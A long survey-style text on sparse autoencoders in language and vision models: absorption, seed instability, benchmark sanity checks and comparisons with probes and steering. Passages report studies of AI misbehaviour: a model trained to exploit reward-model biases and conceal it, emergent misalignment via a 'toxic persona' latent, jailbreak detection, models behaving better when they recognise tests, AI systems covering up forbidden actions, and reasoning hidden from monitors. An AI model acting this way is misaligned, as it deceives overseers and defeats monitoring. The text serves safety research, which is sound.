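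The proof concerns exact descriptions, while a trained SAE only approximates the activations and may not find the best dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same latents, but they have to assume that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

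The uniqueness result does not hold for features that always occur together. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always active together at equal strength. The data then contain only multiples of (1, 1), which the directions (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0) reconstruct just as well. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. The model might still use them separately, for example if a later neuron reads only the first coordinate, but the SAE's training doesn't depend on later neurons.

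### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Hierarchies cause a related problem called absorption. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. As with "dog" and "labrador", the L1 penalty favours a single latent for "short" that includes the "starts with S" direction, so the general latent for S stays inactive on that token.

*A is for Absorption* shows this in an artificial example with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature B occurred only together with feature A, the latent for A stopped responding whenever B was present, and the latent for B took on the direction A + B. The two independent features were unaffected.

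The same thing happens in real SAEs. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent detects tokens that start with S with an F1 score of 81%, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it.

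"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more often in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active at once. The paper's measure probably underestimates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases in which one other latent clearly dominates and the main latent is completely inactive.

This is strong evidence against equating latents with the model's features. The model uses the S direction for "short" as it does for other words, but the latent that seems to represent this direction has gaps that its strongest examples don't reveal. A latent for deceptive text could have similar gaps.

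### Splitting and the search for basic units

Larger dictionaries split general latents into more specific ones, which does little harm if a researcher can find all the parts. In another Gemma Scope SAE, for example, separate latents detect words that begin with "L" and words that begin with "l". But splitting makes it unclear which dictionary size gives the right units.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) argues that no size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list of features that have no smaller parts. The paper tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some can replace latents in the smaller SAE that behave similarly, but others improve it when added, so they carry information that it had missed.

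The paper looks for smaller parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The meta-SAE often breaks a latent into a combination of latents like those in a smaller SAE. In an example from *A is for Absorption*, a latent for Einstein breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

The meta-SAE result is stronger evidence about the dictionary than about the model, because absorption would add the directions for "German" and "physicist" to the Einstein latent even if the model also had a separate feature for Einstein. Leask et al. suggest either looking for basic units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

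### Different seeds, different latents

If the activations determined the dictionary and training found it, the random starting values wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on activations from Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize their similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

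Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

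Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a complete list of the model's features.

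When a latent in one SAE has no match in another, the second SAE may lack the information or may represent it with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to distinguish these cases. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Ablating stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than ablating four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments.

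The unstable latents, however, were concentrated in a part of the activation space, and the subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. In an artificial example of how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but usually learned different directions within the plane each time. Curved concepts can cause the same ambiguity, since latents can tile a circle equally well from any starting point.

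This makes the instability less alarming, but it doesn't make individual latents more trustworthy. The unstable latents still spread over roughly 60% of the dimensions, so knowing their subspace does little to identify which directions in it the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

Some of the instability comes from the training method, since Brzozowski and Chung made runs more alike just by constraining the encoder. Building an SAE from latents that recurred across several runs also improved stability, with almost no loss of explained variance. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 experiment remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

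Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. But SAEs can also agree because they had the same starting point, which is how Brzozowski and Chung explain the reported stability of one design, the archetypal SAE. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between them are weak evidence of shared features.

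### Interpretable latents in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether SAEs also find interpretable latents in untrained models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens.

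In many settings, particularly with larger models, scores were about the same for trained and random models. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Scores then fell to about chance.

One possible explanation is that text itself is sparse, because any passage involves only a few of the things that text can be about. Suppose the input to a layer is Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse strengths but new directions. A random model's activations therefore still encode which word it was given, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

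The latents in random models were simpler. They tended to respond to one token or a few in every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Stability was a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high interpretability scores.

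### SAEs with random parts

Researchers now judge SAEs by more than reconstruction and interpretability. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard benchmark, combines eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent or a few can classify a known concept |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over part of a concept from its main latent |
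| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent is active |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, leaves a classifier for profession accurate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the latents for one class affects only that class |
| RAVEL, a test of causal editing | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others, such as its language |
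| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest |

None of these measures compares the latents with a model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. To match, they gave each SAE 3,200 latents, with 20 active at a time.

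When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

This clearly shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but the test is harsh. By the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, 20 active features out of 3,200 need roughly 100 dimensions, which is all that the artificial activations have. By the same rule, a model the size of LLaMA-2 has far more dimensions to spare. But the artificial features were independent, and correlations between real features would probably make recovery harder. TopK's near-perfect result also shows that the equally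 common features were recoverable, so the other SAEs failed to recover them because of how they were trained.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of their parts held at random values. A frozen decoder has fixed random dictionary directions, and a frozen encoder has fixed random encoder vectors. In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents were:

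| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. If these measures reliably detected the model's features, the trained SAEs should have scored much higher. The small gap on sparse probing may be due to the dictionary's size, because some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

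No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, so the comparison is less damaging to SAEs than the closest scores suggest. The frozen decoder came close on probing with one latent but did much worse on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

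The baselines can also learn a good deal. A soft-frozen direction can move from its random start r to 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any direction orthogonal to r. Its cosine similarity with f is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough to represent the feature partially. Stricter limits are therefore more informative. When directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting points, the baseline scored 0.64 on probing with one latent and 0.68 on causal editing, still fairly close to the trained SAE.

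An SAE with a random decoder can still learn interpretable latents, because interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore a fairer test of these scores, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of SAEs.

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that two SAEs can perform almost equally well on reconstruction and sparse probing with largely different latents. On both measures, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to those trained on 500 million. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, this rose to 29%.

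### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic account, also from October 2026, in which models do have basic features, called atoms. They prove that an SAE too small to represent every atom can still recover the most common ones if its error is close to the lowest possible and it has the right number of active latents. A larger SAE should then keep these features and add rarer ones.

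They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

Splitting sometimes reversed as the dictionaries grew. With 512 latents, one latent covered words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the nearest equivalent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had both specific latents and, again, a general one, which covered at least 93% of each group.

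The smaller SAEs also had fewer active latents per text, and when Peng and colleagues allowed them as many as the largest SAE, the general latent was no longer lost. Too strict a limit on active latents therefore seems to be a main cause of splitting. This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and an added "labrador", because the proof assumes an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE incurs no penalty for using a second latent as long as it stays within its limit.

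The persistence of common features is also compatible with the low agreement between seeds. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which is 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. A large SAE could contain a small set of reproducible, common features and many more rare ones that vary from run to run.

Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on residual streams. This matters because an embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer computes with it. Matches between dictionaries show that different SAEs learn the same directions, but testing whether the model uses those directions would require interventions inside it.

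## Sparse features compared with simpler methods

A dictionary could be useful even if its latents are not the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, but people can also detect or change something in a model with simpler methods, such as a linear probe, a difference of means or a well-written prompt. These take much less compute than training an SAE, so several groups have tested whether SAEs do better on the same tasks.

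### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each text, they recorded the activation vector of Gemma 2 9B at the last token in layer 20. They trained ordinary probes directly on these vectors. To train SAE probes, they passed the vectors through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those.

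Both kinds of probe use labels, and the SAE only supplies the units to choose from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the SAE's units to help when labels are few or unreliable, because a probe restricted to meaningful units has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With many SAEs to choose from, one of them may score well by luck. If ten probes all have a true AUC of 0.90 and each test score is off by about 0.02, the best of the ten will score about 0.93 on average. To avoid this, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and reported only that method's score on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added, so the difference between the two scores shows how much a researcher gains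 from having SAEs available.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAEs brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. In a third test, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

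SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight most relevant latents for three of these tasks and had OpenAI's o1 rank their descriptions by relevance. For a task about the phrase "living room", the eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. The third task seemed to need all eight latents. Readable descriptions can therefore help remove spurious latents, but the gains were small.

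The latents also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then found that simple methods gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that, throughout the project, apparent advantages for SAEs disappeared whenever the team tried hard to find a strong baseline, even though the team had wanted SAEs to do better. The results come from SAEs released in 2024, so they don't show whether newer designs would do better.

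### Detection and steering on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering with them. They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The methods that use labels had 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses containing the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and half were ordinary responses from the model under test. The detection test also contained harder examples that use a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, this could be a text about a dental bridge. Methods that learn a direction from labels, such as the difference of means, detected concepts best, and SAEs were not competitive.

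For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's responses to everyday instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent and relevant response without the concept therefore scores 0, although its average rating is 1.33. This matters because strong steering often makes text incoherent, and weak steering often does nothing.

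Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means did much worse than both but still beat SAEs. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only method based on directions that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It learns one vector w for each concept. The detection score is h · w, with negative values set to zero, and steering adds w in proportion to the highest scores in the text. Training optimises w jointly for detection and steering.

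An SAE could fail this test because its dictionary has no good direction for the concept or because the label is attached to the wrong latent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure rather than using the existing labels. The SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model. The dictionaries therefore contain directions that steer well, and AxBench partly measured how poorly automatic labels identify them. But this improvement depends on supervision, so it doesn't show that unsupervised discovery is enough. A method that Anthropic described in May 2026 might reduce this dependence, since it uses a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with that feature will work.

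### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, a task with practical value. They expected a probe built from a few latents to ignore superficial cues and so work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The training set had 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a role. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

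A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe could use any direction, so it would have done as well as the probe on the original activations if the reconstructions had kept the relevant information. It did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent, as well as spreading the concept over too many latents.

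The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to clean the data. SAE probes revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. Otherwise the linear probe might have relied on them, though Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found them too. They also point out that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many features.

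### Why labels help when the concept is known

A probe for one concept can use any direction in activation space, and it learns which one from labeled examples. An SAE has to divide its latents among everything in its training data, without information about which distinctions a researcher will need later.

Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mixture of 100 latent directions at right angles to each other:

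u = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀) / 10.

Each latent direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with u. The best combination of 20 latents reaches √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, while an ordinary probe can learn u itself. Harmful intent might be such a mixture, with separate latents for weapons, fraud and hacking. If a new prompt activates latents outside the chosen 20, the SAE probe will miss it. Using all the latents would avoid this but lose the simplicity that was supposed to make an SAE probe more robust.

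An SAE is more likely to beat simpler methods when one or a few of its latents match the concept. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and others tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). Ablating latents worked better than the baselines when there was little labelled data. Smith and colleagues consider this a somewhat niche case, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

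Labels give no advantage when researchers don't know what to label, because they can't collect examples of a behaviour no one has thought of. The case for SAEs therefore depends more on what they help people discover.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of discovery is an audit that Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

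Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. This team is a weak baseline for judging SAEs, because it also lacked the training data and every other tool that requires access to the weights.

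*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a follow-up in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

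Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on general data and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They counted a run as successful if the auditor discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited biases in reward models. Access to the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whatever other tools the auditor had. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the connection between them.

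### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment provides stronger evidence for the usefulness of SAEs. Researchers had found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and others at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They ran an SAE on the model before and after this training, listed the latents whose average activation had risen most, and steered with them to see which affected the behaviour.

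The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model reduced them. The main baseline was the original model, rather than another method for finding directions.

Simpler methods can also find such a direction. In the same year, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others took the difference between a Qwen model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and ablating that direction greatly reduced misalignment. The persona vectors described earlier also use a difference of means. But these methods require the researcher to name a behaviour first. The SAE suggested that bad training examples had strengthened the model's representation of a kind of character, an explanation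 that was not in the labels.

### Discovery and control

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) generalizes from results like these. It describes SAEs as a powerful tool for finding the unexpected, but recommends building a dataset when there is already something clear to study.

The tests of probing, detection and steering support the advice about known concepts well. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests, and subtracting a vector for this awareness brought the rate back up to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The regular-expression study and the result by Jørgensen and Hansen show that SAEs can sometimes compete with simpler methods, but the researchers still needed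 some labelled data in both cases.

The evidence for discovery is less conclusive. Besides the hidden objective, Google DeepMind mentions latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans its words in advance. These findings show that SAEs can lead researchers to things they weren't looking for, but few were tested to see whether another method would have found the same thing. In the available comparisons, simple methods matched SAEs at finding problems in datasets, and a general SAE didn't help the auditing agents. A dictionary can also miss a concept that was rare in the training data, and a researcher who didn't already know about the concept would have no way of noticing.

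### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in it, but said SAEs would remain one of their tools. They found it hard to tell which flaws in SAEs are fundamental and which can be fixed, and considered the Matryoshka SAE an encouraging sign.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more critical of this work. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would make possible. The team now starts with a measurable safety task and tries prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before more complicated methods.

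The team still supports some research on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes searching for evidence that a model is scheming as a good goal for this research, but rejects lower reconstruction error as a goal in itself. This judgment about usefulness does not settle whether models have sparse features. The post also acknowledges that undirected basic research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and that team members disagree about how much of it to do.

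### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, keep the idea of compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but use written text in place of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models, both of which start as copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
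2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while ordinary training teaches the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

This error does not measure whether the text is readable, and early runs sometimes ended in gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. Explained variance rises from 30–40% after training on the summaries to 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

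The NLA's descriptions have helped explain real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

They also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any NLA description referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. There is no correct answer to check the measure against, and on a blackmail test it detected less awareness than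 the model openly expressed.

In the hidden-objective audit, agents with an NLA found the root cause even without access to the training data. The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

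The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can include claims the text doesn't support. For example, a description may name a particular king when the text only mentions the dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several tokens. A more serious concern is that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and writing hundreds of tokens about each activation makes it impractical to cover a long conversation.

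Fraser-Taliente and colleagues criticise SAEs for their fixed vocabulary, their unpredictable gaps, and the work needed to interpret each latent. But they also say that SAEs take less compute to run and, as simple operations on the activations, leave less room for invention. In one case they used SAE features to check an NLA's explanation of why Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and confirmed that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. They present NLAs as a complement to existing methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says it has learned a great deal from SAEs. A month later, in June 2026, it published work on a new type of SAE and still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

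### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

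Methods that read activations are becoming more urgent for two reasons. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, since Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Reading what models write may also become a less dependable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Neither reason favours SAEs over probes or NLAs.

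The change in priorities affects the original purpose of SAEs, which was to supply the components for a full explanation. It is weaker evidence about their value for narrower tasks, because a team can make such a change without having compared the methods.

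## Linear concepts and sparse features in vision transformers

Image models easily pass the simplest test of linear representation. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the final CLS vectors of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions. The classifier chose the correct class out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 83% of the validation images. It is harder to show that an SAE can find such directions without labels, that each direction has one meaning, and that the model uses them. Most studies of these questions use DINOv2 or CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

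### Patches and whole-image vectors

A text token usually suggests a meaning by itself, so a list of the tokens that activate a latent often suggests a label for it. An image patch has no such meaning, since a grey square of 16 by 16 pixels could be part of a road, a cloud or an elephant.

Researchers can train an SAE on patch vectors or on one vector for the whole image, usually the CLS token. A whole-image latent can indicate that an image contains a dog, which is enough for classification, but not where the dog is. A person looking at the latent's top images therefore has to guess which of their shared features it responds to. A patch SAE gives a map of where each latent is active and has much more training data. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images provide 1.2 million CLS vectors but, at 196 patches each, about 235 million patch vectors.

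*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that latents were much easier to interpret when people saw the most active patch as well as the whole image. This was especially important in the early layers, where latents that had seemed meaningless turned out to detect patterns within a patch. One latent in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but is inactive when the same corner is split across several patches.

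### When the active patch is not the cause

Even a map of the patches where a latent is active can fail to show what activates it, because attention can carry information to a patch from anywhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a latent in CLIP that they label "despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of background floor where nothing suggests despair. It responds to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, but only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

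To find such causes, Han and colleagues traced the latent's activation backwards through the SAE and the transformer, dividing it among the input patches according to how much each contributed. They tested the result by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of estimated importance. The latent's activation recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first. Mostly blank images are unusual inputs, but both methods were tested on them.

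They also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the cause of the activation. Such latents were rare before layer 9, and the few found there were active only on the CLS token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so even in that layer the most active patches were a fair guide to the cause for most latents. Judging what counted as a match was subjective, however.

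### Finding and editing visual concepts

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on patch vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP latent is active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another is active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. They looked for equivalents in DINOv2, and the closest match for the Brazil latent was most active on lamps.

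Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned cultural concepts from captions and that DINOv2 lacks these concepts. This is plausible, but not finding a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks it. SAEs trained on language models miss many concepts that the models represent, and training an SAE with a different random seed produces different latents.

To test what a latent does, Stevens and colleagues change its activation from f to f′, rebuild the patch vector, and add back the part of the original that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. For one latent with direction v, this gives

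x′ = x + (f′ − f)v.

The edit is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on the patch. Setting f′ to zero removes the latent's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged, including the SAE's errors. Editing latents for birds' markings changed the species a classifier predicted, and suppressing latents for sand or grass removed those regions from a segmentation map while preserving the rest of the scene. The edited vectors go to a task-specific decoder, so these tests mainly show which directions affect that decoder's output. They are weaker evidence about how the vision transformer's own layers use those directions.

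In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) instead edited the input to a language model. They used LLaVA, which answers questions about images by feeding patch vectors from CLIP into a language model. Setting a single latent to a fixed value on every patch could make LLaVA mention a concept that was not in the image or leave out one that was. They did not change the language model, so it must already have been sensitive to the latent's direction. Unlike Stevens and colleagues, they passed on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error, so some of the change in an answer could come from imperfect reconstruction.

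Olson and colleagues steered the image generator Stable Diffusion through SAE latents in its text encoder. The result supports steering with SAEs in general but provides little evidence about how models represent images.

### Unfamiliar images

Olson and colleagues also tested whether a classifier works better on SAE latents than on the original CLS vectors. They trained both versions on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on other kinds of image. The percentages of correct answers were:

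| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

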